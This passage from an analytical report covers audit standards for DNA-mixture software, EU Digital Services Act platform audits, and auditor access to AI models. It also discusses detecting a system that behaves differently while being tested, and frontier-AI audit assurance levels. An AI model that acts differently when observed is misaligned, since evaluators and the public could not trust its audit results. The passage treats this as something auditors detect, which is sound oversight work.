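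Under ASB 018, labs "shall address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision, and under a separate clause they must "consider the effect of overestimating and underestimating the number of contributors". A lab can therefore measure error rates using the correct number, then change the number in a few runs and note whether the ratio rises or falls. This satisfies both clauses without showing how often analysts' mistakes produce wrong results. The board also defined the "system" as software, or software and hardware, which leaves out the person who operates it.

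Sample selection had a similar weakness. Relatives share more alleles than strangers, so the software is more likely to implicate someone whose brother left the DNA. Labs often encounter mixtures from relatives in casework. Colorado and Maryland deliberately made such mixtures, but the other three reports only describe samples with "varying" amounts of allele sharing, which would be true of almost any set. Under the standard, labs are to represent the range of samples they intend to analyse, but they don't have to write that range down. The same clause lists the number of contributors, the mixture proportions and the amount of DNA, but shared alleles appear only in the definitions.

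The labs rarely said in advance what would count as a failure. All five expected true contributors to get "high" ratios, but none said how high. In Maryland's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%, and the lab concluded that the software had performed as expected. In New York's 2016 audit, except for one four-person mixture, repeated runs on the same data gave values within a factor of ten, which the lab called "close". The board's definition of validation refers to "predetermined specifications", but labs don't have to set any.

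The amount of testing also varied widely, as the numbers of samples in two of the audits show.

| Test | New York, 2021 | Maryland, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity, two-person mixtures | 169 | 30 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, five-person mixtures | 40 | 17 |
| Precision (variation between repeated runs) | 8 | 1 |

If the software fails on one in ten five-person mixtures, a lab that tests 17 independent samples has about a 17% chance of seeing no failure, compared with about 1.5% for a lab that tests 40. Both sample sizes can count as "sufficient", because the board set no minimum and did not ask labs to justify their choice. Palm Beach's lab relied on its validation of an earlier version of STRmix and on its other experiments instead of running a separate precision test on its new version.

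When errors appeared, the labs tended to explain them away. New York's 2016 report describes false positives as "not a failure of STRmix", and its 2021 report calls some wrong results "non-intuitive". The 2021 report argues that a trained analyst would notice certain errors and rerun the program, but the lab had not tested whether analysts do. Colorado's lab advised caution, but no lab used the errors to rule out any type of sample.

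Some labs decided to report weak results as inconclusive, for example likelihood ratios between 0.001 and 1,000. This protects people against small errors, but not against a very large ratio for an innocent person who shares many alleles with the true contributor. ASB 018 repeatedly refers to a system's "limitations" but does not define the word or require labs to list the limitations they find.

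Outsiders would struggle to fill these gaps from the reports. Several give the range of DNA amounts but not of mixture proportions. New York's 2016 report describes the ratios for people who had not contributed as very low, but shows their values only as dots on scatterplots, where several false positives are visible. The board required studies to be documented, but said only that the documentation "should" allow others to reproduce them.

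Readers may not learn who did the validation work. Colorado's report opens with a memo recording that ESR, the company behind STRmix, submitted the summary and data files for the lab. ASB 018 states that "the laboratory shall validate" the system but doesn't specify which tasks the lab must do itself.

### Warnings before publication

Commenters on drafts of ASB 018 had predicted much of this. The AAFS Standards Board published their objections with its replies. One commenter warned that labs could run studies that met the standard but were "wholly inadequate". The board classed the comment as "non-actionable" because it lacked specifics.

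Other commenters asked for specific tests. One wanted mandatory tests that assume one and two contributors too many, and another wanted mandatory tests on mixtures of relatives' DNA. The board refused both, saying that more detailed requirements would be "overly proscriptive". It answered a further request about relatives by pointing to a new clause on testing multiple propositions, but the published clause does not mention relatives. When a commenter asked how much variation between runs was acceptable, the board deleted the sentence about measuring the variation and gave no limit.

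The board had a better argument against a minimum sample size. A lab might test only a few four-person mixtures, conclude that they are too difficult, and decide never to interpret them. Another lab that plans to use such mixtures as evidence needs to test many of them. Any single minimum would be too high for the first lab or too low for the second. But the commenter had also suggested a rule for how a lab must determine that its sample is large enough, and the board's argument is not a reason to reject that rule.

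In a second round of comments, the AAFS Standards Board strengthened one clause, changing "should" to "shall" for tests of the number of contributors. It refused to make the standard binding on software that labs had already validated or to require comparison with other programs.

### Compliance as evidence in court

Federal judges in the United States decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. They consider, among other things, whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its error rate, and whether standards govern its use. Compliance with ASB 018 can therefore help prosecutors get evidence admitted.

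It did so in the case of Hunter Anderson, whom prosecutors charged with illegally possessing a gun. A Pennsylvania police lab found several people's DNA on the gun but could not determine whether any of it was Anderson's. Cybergenetics then analysed the DNA with its program TrueAllele, a rival to STRmix, and reported a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. To prove compliance with ASB 018, the government submitted Cybergenetics' own paragraph-by-paragraph assessment against the standard. (The July 2023 version of this self-assessment, Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Casework System*, runs to nine pages.) Brann (2023), in *United States v. Anderson*, accepted that TrueAllele complied and counted this in favour of admitting the evidence.

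Adams, later one of the researchers on the ASB 018 study, testified for Anderson. The defence argued that TrueAllele did not meet the standard because its founder had said that it needed no calibration. Brann replied that the standard's sentence about calibration was in an annex and was worded as if calibration would be done, but did not require it. The board had labelled the annex binding, but the sentence contains no "shall". Even a hearing on compliance could depend on the status of one sentence, and a ruling on that point shows little about how often the software errs.

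The appeal court upheld the decision in March 2026. Bove wrote in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026) that assessing reliability is not "a check-the-box exercise" and that disagreements about compliance were a matter for cross-examination. The evidence also went well beyond compliance. The government had identified 42 validation studies, eight of them peer reviewed, and five other programs had given similar ratios for the same DNA. But Anderson had pleaded guilty after losing the first ruling, so no jury heard the cross-examination.

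Judges have also used validation studies to keep DNA results out. According to Jin and colleagues, federal courts did so in *United States v. Ortiz* (2024) and *United States v. Johnston* (2025) because the samples fell outside the range the labs had validated. In Johnston's case, six biological relatives had used the comforter the DNA came from. The judge also cited gaps in that lab's capability and the government's failure to give the lab necessary facts, according to *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a page by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, an organization that supported Johnston when the government appealed. In *United States v. Lewis* (2020), a federal judge in Minnesota excluded part of the DNA evidence and admitted the rest.

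The judge in *Anderson* asked whether the developer had met the standard, while the judges who excluded evidence asked whether the lab had validated the software for samples like the one in the case. The second question is much more useful to a defendant, but a court can answer it only if the lab has made its limits clear.

### Precise criteria and their costs

Lam and colleagues propose a "criterion audit" to remove this kind of ambiguity. Each criterion must be a condition the auditor can verify or observe, and the evidence must allow an unambiguous opinion on whether the system meets it. The auditor publishes the result for each criterion and an overall outcome. In their criteria for New York's hiring law, for example, a company must name someone accountable for the risk of bias, define that person's duties and prove they were carried out.

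The same approach could tighten ASB 018 without dictating every lab's methods. The right-hand column below is an illustration.

| Wording in ASB 018 | A requirement that a lab could clearly fail |
|---|---|
| "consider the effect of overestimating and underestimating the number of contributors" | Report error rates based on analysts' own estimates, separately for each true number of contributors |
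| "address" sensitivity and specificity | State the acceptable error rates before testing, and whether each type of sample met them |
| "perform sufficient studies" | Explain the choice of sample size and how small a failure rate it could detect |
| "demonstrate the potential limitations" | List the types of sample on which the lab will not use the software |

A lab could still choose its own thresholds and sample sizes, but it would have to disclose them, and a defence expert could challenge them. Jin and colleagues similarly would require every lab to state the range it intends to cover, without requiring every lab to test five-person mixtures. They also want standards to specify who does each task. SWGDAM, a working group sponsored by the FBI, may move standards some way in this direction. Its draft *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module* combines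 minimum requirements with best-practice guidelines.

Lam and colleagues acknowledge that precise audit rules have drawbacks. If the rules are too restrictive, auditors may tick boxes and miss the purpose of the law. Companies could also study the published criteria and learn to game them. The researchers favour having the company do its own testing and the auditor check the evidence. This saves effort and separates the tester from the judge, but they concede that direct testing by the auditor may protect better against rubber-stamping.

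Their own criteria also leave room for judgement. One requires "appropriate evaluation of relevant risks", and two competent auditors could easily disagree about what is appropriate. All the researchers work for BABL AI, a company that sells these audits, and they disclose that wider adoption would benefit its business. Their experience from their own audits helps show that the method is workable, but they do not compare how many defects auditors find under precise and loose criteria.

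A clear criterion can also measure the wrong thing. If a standard had required health scores to predict costs within a stated margin, Optum's algorithm could have passed while underestimating how ill Black patients were. New York's hiring law specifies its metrics in detail but does not require a tool to pass the audit. Some auditors of large online platforms have adopted their clients' definitions of vague legal terms.

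Jin and colleagues therefore recommend that people other than the standard's users help write it. Labs want flexibility and have limited resources, whereas defence lawyers want documentation they can challenge. ASB 018's history suggests that inviting comments is not enough. Commenters had asked for several of the tests that the researchers later found missing, and the board had the power to refuse.

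## Audits of large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to "diligently" assess "systemic risks" and to reduce them, but leaves much of what this means undefined. Auditors of these platforms therefore have to work with vague wording, similar to the wording that let crime labs choose their own tests.

The Act governs how online services handle illegal content, advertising, recommendations and users' complaints. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission decides which services meet that threshold. Its list includes Facebook, TikTok, Wikipedia, Zalando and Pornhub, and in August 2026 it added ChatGPT as a search engine. The Commission also enforces the rules against these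 services and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

### How the yearly audit works

Article 37 of the Act requires each of these services to hire an independent firm at least once a year to audit its compliance. The firm gives a separate opinion on each obligation: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If an opinion is anything other than "positive", the firm must recommend specific measures. The platform then publishes the audit along with an implementation report, which explains what it will do about each recommendation or why it declines to follow it.

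A 2024 delegated regulation supplementing the Act requires auditors to provide a "reasonable level of assurance", state their criteria, and explain why if they cannot reach a conclusion on an obligation. Under the regulation, a negative opinion on any one obligation makes the overall audit opinion negative.

Most of the auditors come from financial auditing. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to John Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

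### Why most opinions are positive and most platforms fail

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
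| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

In the second round, only the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive overall opinion. Snapchat's was positive with comments, and the auditor of Facebook and Instagram did not give either platform an overall opinion.

The failure rate is high because a negative opinion on any one obligation makes the overall opinion negative. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, the 2025 audit of the social network X (formerly Twitter), covers 75 obligations. If a platform had an independent 6% chance of a negative opinion on each of 75 obligations, it would have about a 99% chance of failing overall. The actual failure rate was lower, at 83%, partly because negative opinions cluster on certain platforms. A reader therefore learns very little from the overall opinion, since a platform that sent some notices late gets the same result as one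 that failed a dozen obligations.

The percentages for individual obligations can mislead too. They exclude obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion, so a platform's figures can improve when its auditor stops giving opinions on the difficult ones. The fall in negative opinions from 11% to 6% may partly reflect better compliance, but it could also reflect these exclusions and the addition of four platforms that published their first audits in 2025.

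KPMG, whose Dutch firm publishes the benchmark, calls the change a "steady improvement". Anyone can check the counts against the published reports, but the interpretation is KPMG's, and KPMG has an interest in how the audits look because it also conducts them. It audited TikTok and AliExpress in the first round.

In KPMG's benchmark, Article 16(5) drew the most negative opinions of any obligation in 2025, at 43%. It requires platforms to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. An auditor can check compliance by looking at whether the notices went out on time. The duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks drew far fewer negative opinions, as the next table shows.

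| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks (34.1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how design and algorithms affect the risks (34.2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the supporting documents (34.3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Mitigate the risks (35.1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Platforms did best on keeping documents, which is the easiest of the four duties to audit. On the other three, auditors mostly made comments or reached no conclusion, and they seldom failed a platform.

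Platforms began publishing the third round of audits in late 2026. Some reports were still missing when Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed the documents on 1 December in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, so the round could not yet be fully compared with earlier ones. Most companies now compared their child protection measures with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe alternatives and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

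### Criteria that come from the platform

An auditor checking whether a platform acts "promptly" must first decide what counts as prompt. Daniel Holznagel read most of the first-round reports for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* and found that auditors mostly avoided such decisions. In its audit of Facebook, EY copied the text of each article as its criterion and added the "Management's definition" of unclear words where one existed. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no place where EY interpreted the Act itself or called Meta's definition inadequate.

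Two firms have audited X's compliance with Article 14(4), which requires platforms to enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". FTI Consulting's 2024 audit, which X published as *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), found that X appeared to treat verified accounts and accounts with many followers differently from ordinary ones, and recommended consistent procedures. X declined the recommendation in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), saying that context matters and that posts from large accounts need priority because they spread further.

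A year later BDO defined the phrase from Article 14(4) as "Performed in accordance with X's policies". Under that definition X complies if it follows its own policies, even if they favour large accounts. The procedures BDO listed were enquiring of X and inspecting X's rules. BDO gave a positive opinion, made no recommendation and did not mention the unequal treatment that FTI had reported.

In another entry, on the duty to explain content moderation in the terms and conditions, BDO gave a "Positive" opinion but stated that X "partially complied", and again recommended nothing. The inconsistency may be a drafting error, but readers of the published report cannot tell which statement is wrong.

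Auditors who rely on a platform's own benchmarks have some excuse, because the delegated regulation requires them to base their criteria on information from the platform, including those benchmarks. Holznagel argues that this can only mean using compatible measurements, since Article 37 requires an assessment of compliance with the Act, not with the company's reading of it. He accepts that auditors who interpret the law for themselves will sometimes disagree, but thinks the disagreement would help regulators and platforms work out what the law requires.

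Holznagel also sees a benefit in the definitions, because companies had not previously disclosed many of them. Facebook's audit revealed that the company defines "timely" handling of a complaint as within 72 hours. The Act also requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook does this after seven infringements in a year, by blocking the user for 24 hours in the affected region. Holznagel calls this threshold surprisingly friendly to infringers. Now that it is public, regulators and campaigners can challenge it, even though the auditor did not.

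### Limited testing and no assurance on algorithms

Holznagel had hoped to read about auditors logging in on a phone and trying things out, but the audit reports describe tests in little detail. For example, EY checked whether Facebook confirms receipt of reports of illegal content by inspecting "a submission" and noting that an automatic confirmation followed. EY does not describe what kinds of submission, user or device it tried.

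The Act requires large platforms to offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling, meaning the analysis of a user's personal data. Facebook and Instagram offered this option but did not keep the user's choice. Campaign groups had already found this, but EY did not treat it as a problem. An auditor might have caught it with more testing, such as switching profiling off and returning to the app later.

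Critics consider FTI's audit of X better than most, but some of its positive opinions were based on little testing. The Act bans advertising that profiles people using sensitive personal data. FTI reduced its planned tests of X's compliance with this ban because the experts it needed to consult were unavailable. X gave FTI only a small sample of the list of terms that advertisers may not use for targeting, and treated the list as legally privileged. FTI acknowledged that it could not fully substantiate the process, yet gave a positive opinion with "a high level of assurance".

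Testing matters most for recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which posts and videos people see, because they are among the main sources of the risks that platforms must assess under Article 34 and mitigate under Article 35. According to Albert, who reviewed all 19 first-round reports, auditors largely checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. In its audit of YouTube, EY inspected the scoring criteria and the rationale for each risk's likelihood and severity ratings, but the report does not indicate that EY formed its own view of the risks.

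The auditors' recommendations were procedural as well. Platforms must do an extra risk assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact. In at least three audits, including Deloitte's of Booking.com and EY's of Google Search, the auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do one. None of these auditors said that the platform should have assessed a particular feature before launching it.

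Several reports also give no assurance about the algorithms themselves. EY stated in its YouTube audit that it did not express "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of algorithmic systems. KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's of LinkedIn contain similar statements. EY explained that it had examined the algorithms only as far as needed to assess compliance. It added that algorithms may not consistently work as intended and may carry their programmers' biases, but both are good reasons to examine an algorithm more closely. A reader could easily mistake a positive opinion on YouTube's risk assessment for independent confirmation that its recommendations are reasonably safe, which EY expressly declined to give.

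The delegated regulation requires auditors to test algorithms only where they have "reasonable doubts". Holznagel argues that research, journalism and whistleblowers had already raised plenty of such doubts. By 2025, auditors were giving no negative opinions on the two articles specifically about recommender systems, according to KPMG. Those articles require platforms to explain their main ranking factors and to offer a feed without profiling, so a platform can comply with both even if its recommendations harm people.

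### No opinion during an investigation

Auditors also withheld opinions on many duties that the Commission was investigating. In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. In both cases, these included the main duties on systemic risk and the protection of minors. Financial auditors call this a disclaimer of opinion.

EY said it could not obtain enough evidence for a conclusion because the Commission might hold significant information that contradicted its findings. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, recommended this approach in a position paper. Albert thinks the unstated reason is liability, because an auditor that clears a platform could face legal or professional challenges if the Commission then finds a breach. He acknowledges that the law is new and has no settled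 benchmarks, which makes such a disagreement more likely.

The evidence argument is weak because an auditor never has all the evidence, and EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully with its requests about the investigations. EY could have reported what it found and warned that the Commission might know more. FTI did roughly that for X, stating that its conclusions did not prejudge any official proceedings. Holznagel adds that Article 37 does not explicitly let auditors skip a duty under investigation. The fear of liability is easier to understand, but it keeps auditors silent on the duties where regulators already suspect a problem. Albert noted in December 2025 that the Commission had not formally addressed the practice.

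### X changes its auditor

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023. FTI audited X between March and August 2024 and gave opinions even on the duties the Commission was investigating. FTI was the only first-round auditor to give negative opinions on systemic risk.

FTI found that X had not fully assessed the risks of each of its recommender systems. X also treated its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which it leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people, only as a safeguard, and FTI wanted it to consider whether the policy also created risks. X measured whether its safeguards worked only by how much prohibited content its systems missed and users then reported, so FTI could not confirm that the safeguards reduced risk. FTI also gave negative opinions on several other duties, including those on manipulative interface design, the protection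 of minors, explanations of how X ranks posts, and X's public reports on its content moderation.

X rejected the auditor's recommendations on risk assessment, mitigation and its public archive of advertisements, each time because the Commission was investigating and its decision might conflict with the auditor's findings. It also declined to introduce stronger age checks, arguing that few of its users were minors and that the Act does not oblige platforms to collect extra personal data to identify them. However, X fixed a contact page that was hard to find, promised a fuller explanation of its content recommendations in its terms of service, and agreed to publish the accuracy of its content moderation by language.

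X then replaced FTI with BDO. BDO gave no opinion on ten obligations under investigation, including every systemic risk duty on which FTI had failed X. X said there had been no relevant events during the period for another 14 obligations, so BDO checked only the design of X's processes for these. One of them was the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. The remaining 51 opinions were positive or positive with comments.

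BDO's overall opinion on X in 2025 was "Negative", although it had not given a negative opinion on any single obligation. BDO wrote that without the ten gaps, the result would have been positive with comments. The "Negative" therefore did not mean that BDO had found a breach. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram dealt with similar gaps by giving no overall opinion, so two platforms can get different overall results for the same reason.

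Albert believes that X replaced FTI with BDO because it could expect BDO to withhold opinions. The published record is consistent with that. BDO belonged to the coalition that recommended withholding them, and of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. But Albert infers X's motive from the sequence of events and quotes no explanation from the company. The Act allows platforms to change auditors, and some other EU rules require it periodically to protect auditors' independence. Whatever X intended, its 2025 audit contains no independent judgement on whether it had fixed its risk assessments.

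### The Commission's findings as a check

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches: X's paid blue checkmark deceived users, its advertising archive was neither transparent nor reliably accessible, and X failed to give researchers the required access to public data. X's two audits had covered the same duties.

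| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deceptive design | Negative | No conclusion | Breach |
| Public archive of advertisements | Positive on its contents; positive with comments on access and on removed advertisements | No conclusion | Breach |
| Researchers' access to public data | Positive | No conclusion | Breach |

FTI's audit was more informative than BDO's, but it gave no negative opinion on two of the three duties. FTI noticed that the archive was hard to search and that the download file was becoming impractically large, but treated these as matters for improvement. Its negative opinion on the third duty, deceptive design, may have had a different basis from the Commission's, because in its summary FTI criticises X for lacking a reliable process to spot manipulative designs and does not mention the checkmark.

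Three duties on one platform are far too few to estimate how often these audits miss a breach. The Commission also had investigative powers and much more time than FTI. Its decision did not cover systemic risk, so it neither confirmed nor contradicted FTI's criticism of X in that area. Still, a positive opinion from the most critical auditor of the first round was not reliable evidence that X complied.

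The Commission's investigations are a slow check on the auditors' work. It fined X two years after opening its investigation, and platforms published two rounds of audits in the meantime. According to KPMG, by January 2026 the Commission had opened 15 investigations under the Act and concluded three, one with a fine and two with binding promises from the platforms.

Much larger fines in 2026 brought the total to €870 million by December, with AliExpress and Temu accounting for 86% of it, according to *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026). AliExpress was fined €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. The public had little warning from either company's audits. AliExpress was one of four platforms whose first-round auditors withheld opinions on systemic risk, and Temu had not published an audit by December 2025.

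The Commission relies on an audit to check whether X has corrected its advertising archive and researchers' access. The plan described in *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) gives X six months from July 2026 to make the changes, after which X must submit an independent audit of them. X declined audit recommendations in 2024, but this time it must carry out every one in full. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had judged the plan's audit measures insufficient. The Commission still accepted the plan, after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

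## What the auditor is allowed to examine

When FTI checked whether X obeyed the ban on sensitive advertising profiles, it had only a small sample of X's list of forbidden terms. Every audit has some limit on what the auditor can examine. Some auditors can only send questions to a system and read the answers. Others can inspect the model, the data behind it and the company's internal records, or interview the staff who built it. This access determines which conclusions an auditor can support.

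### From outputs to internal records

Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit, because it produces evidence about the specific system that people will use. Information about how the developers built it is less conclusive. Two models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy and fairness, since the result also depends on the learning algorithm, its settings and the model's starting parameters. If the training data barely covers some group, an auditor has good reason to test how the model treats that group, but the gap in the data doesn't show that the model treats them badly.

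Black-box testing has practical advantages too. An auditor can try situations that have not yet arisen, and can reuse the same test after the developer redesigns the model. This kind of test works better on software than on people. Recruiters would need a lot of time to grade a batch of test applications, and could easily grade them differently than they would at work.

An auditor with access to the training procedure can see what the developers trained the system to optimize. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking algorithm began giving an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. The public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have pushed Facebook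 to justify the weighting or drop it. In the health score audit, the researchers could explain the bias because they knew that the developers had trained the algorithm to predict costs. But outsiders seldom see the training procedure because it is arguably a company's most valuable secret.

A company can also disclose a model's "skeleton", meaning its architecture and the way its components fit together, without the weights (the numbers the model learned in training). When X released the skeleton of its recommendation system, outsiders learned that it drew about half of each user's feed from accounts the user followed and half from other accounts. An auditor can use a skeleton to catch a false description of a product, but not to determine how the product behaves, because models with identical skeletons can behave very differently.

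An auditor who has the model's weights can examine the model itself as well as its answers. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every part. Some auditors get intermediate access, for example to the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers before it chose one. This can greatly reduce testing, because an auditor who sees that a harmful answer had a probability of 1 in 1,000 does not need to run the model repeatedly until it appears.

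Stephen Casper and colleagues argued for more access in a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Auditors who have a model's weights can mount stronger attacks on it, study the internal causes of its behaviour, and train it further to see what else it can do. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, data, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests. Auditors could then scrutinise how the developer worked and aim their tests at likely weak points.

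Cen and Alur agree that black-box access is not always enough, partly because much of US law considers developers' intent. But they think auditors often do not need access to the entire training process, because nobody can tailor an audit to every AI system on the market. That argument is strong for hiring tools, which many small vendors sell. It is weaker for the most capable models, because only a few companies build them and auditors could study each in depth.

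*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can do harm even if its developer only uses it internally. To assess that risk, an auditor needs internal records and interviews with staff, including evidence of how the company makes safety decisions.

Non-public material also helps an auditor check a company's account of its own evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a February 2026 risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with access to additional non-public material from the company. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and had cited a survey of its staff. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no", and that the survey was too small and coarse to provide much evidence about risk. METR accepted Anthropic's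 conclusion only because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose that an auditor sends a system *n* requests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

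(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an auditor runs n independent, randomly sampled trials and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above the bound, more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one failure. So 300 trials without a failure rule out rates above 1 in 100 at that confidence level, and it takes about 30,000 to rule out rates above 1 in 10,000. Even that may be too weak for a popular product. A chatbot that answers 10 million requests a day and fails once in 10,000 would fail 1,000 times a day.

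A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. An auditor who sees one failure in 30,000 trials can rule out only rates above about 1.6 in 10,000. To restore the bound of 1 in 10,000, the auditor would need about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure.

The bound holds only if the auditor draws the trials from the same mix of requests that the system receives in use. Imagine that an auditor tests a chatbot only in English, and that 1% of its users write in other languages. The chatbot could fail every one of those users without affecting the test. If a share *s* of real use is missing from the test, the best available bound on the overall failure rate is:

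*s* + (1 − *s*) × 3/*n*

With *s* at 1% and 30,000 clean trials, the bound is about 1.01%, roughly 100 times higher than the 1 in 10,000 that the auditor might have reported. Another million trials in English would hardly lower the bound.

Trials that resemble one another cause a similar problem. An auditor might write 300 questions and reword each 100 times to reach 30,000 trials. If the different wordings of a question usually succeed or fail together, they provide little more evidence than 300 trials would, and the bound is closer to 1 in 100.

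Many auditors choose difficult or hostile requests, which is a sensible way to find defects. But the failure rate on those requests does not measure the failure rate in ordinary use, and even if the system passes every one, auditors cannot use that result to calculate an upper limit on the ordinary rate.

### Comparing the auditor's interface with the public service

Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, but a system may behave differently when someone is testing it. An auditor can check for this by comparing answers from the interface the company provides for the audit with answers from the service the public uses. Auditors of online platforms already use programs that pose as ordinary users, and volunteers could also pass on the answers they receive.

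If answers from the audited version differ from the public service's by more than chance would explain, the audit results may not apply to the public service. This can happen for ordinary reasons, such as the company updating one version before the other or the public service personalising its answers. The auditor should put the same questions to both over the same period and ask the company to explain any remaining difference.

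If a system always gives the same answer to a given question, the auditor can compare answers pair by pair and use the 3/*n* bound again. If 3,000 representative pairs contain no mismatch, the auditor can rule out a mismatch rate above 1 in 1,000. Chatbots usually vary their answers, so two different answers to one question prove little. The auditor has to compare rates instead, such as how often each source refuses a request.

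The number of answers needed depends mostly on the smallest difference that the auditor wants to detect. It also depends on how common the behaviour is, and on how much risk of a false alarm or a missed difference the auditor will accept. If the two rates are *a* and *b*, a standard approximation for the number of answers needed from each source is:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

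The factor 7.85 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Rate in one source | Rate in the other | Answers needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
| 10% | 11% | about 14,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

Because the formula squares the difference, a gap one-fifth as large takes more than twenty times as many answers to detect. Differences that affect only some topics are also easy to miss. If the refusal rate rises from 10% to 15% on a tenth of the questions and stays the same on the rest, the overall rate rises only to 10.5%, which would take about 58,000 answers from each source to detect. An auditor who suspects a particular topic will do much better by comparing the answers on that topic separately.

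A match between the audited model and the public service covers only the kinds of questions that the auditor compared. The method also cannot be used for a model that only a company's own staff use, because there is no public service to compare it with.

### Objections from trade secrecy and security

The more an auditor can see of a system, the closer they come to being able to rebuild it. Cen and Alur accept that very broad access could therefore erode a company's competitive advantage, or help attackers find weaknesses. Some laws limit access for such reasons. California's privacy law, for example, does not require a business to reveal trade secrets in its risk assessments.

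The security worry also applies to auditors' own systems. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information got out in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security. An auditor that held the secrets of several AI companies would be a much more attractive target.

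Brundage and colleagues propose matching the auditor's access to the scope of the audit and to how much confidence readers need in it. A company could show its most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. For material too sensitive even for that, an AI system could produce a summary or run the analysis. Companies have long opened confidential records to financial auditors and potential buyers under similar arrangements. Using an AI system is newer, and the auditor would have to establish that its summaries were reliable.

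Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. Anthropic has adopted part of this approach. The company explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, it had begun to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR would publish its conclusions.

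### AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell them. The scale is for audits of "frontier" AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
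| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company provides | Conclusions about a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Conclusions about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions again | Conclusions about the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
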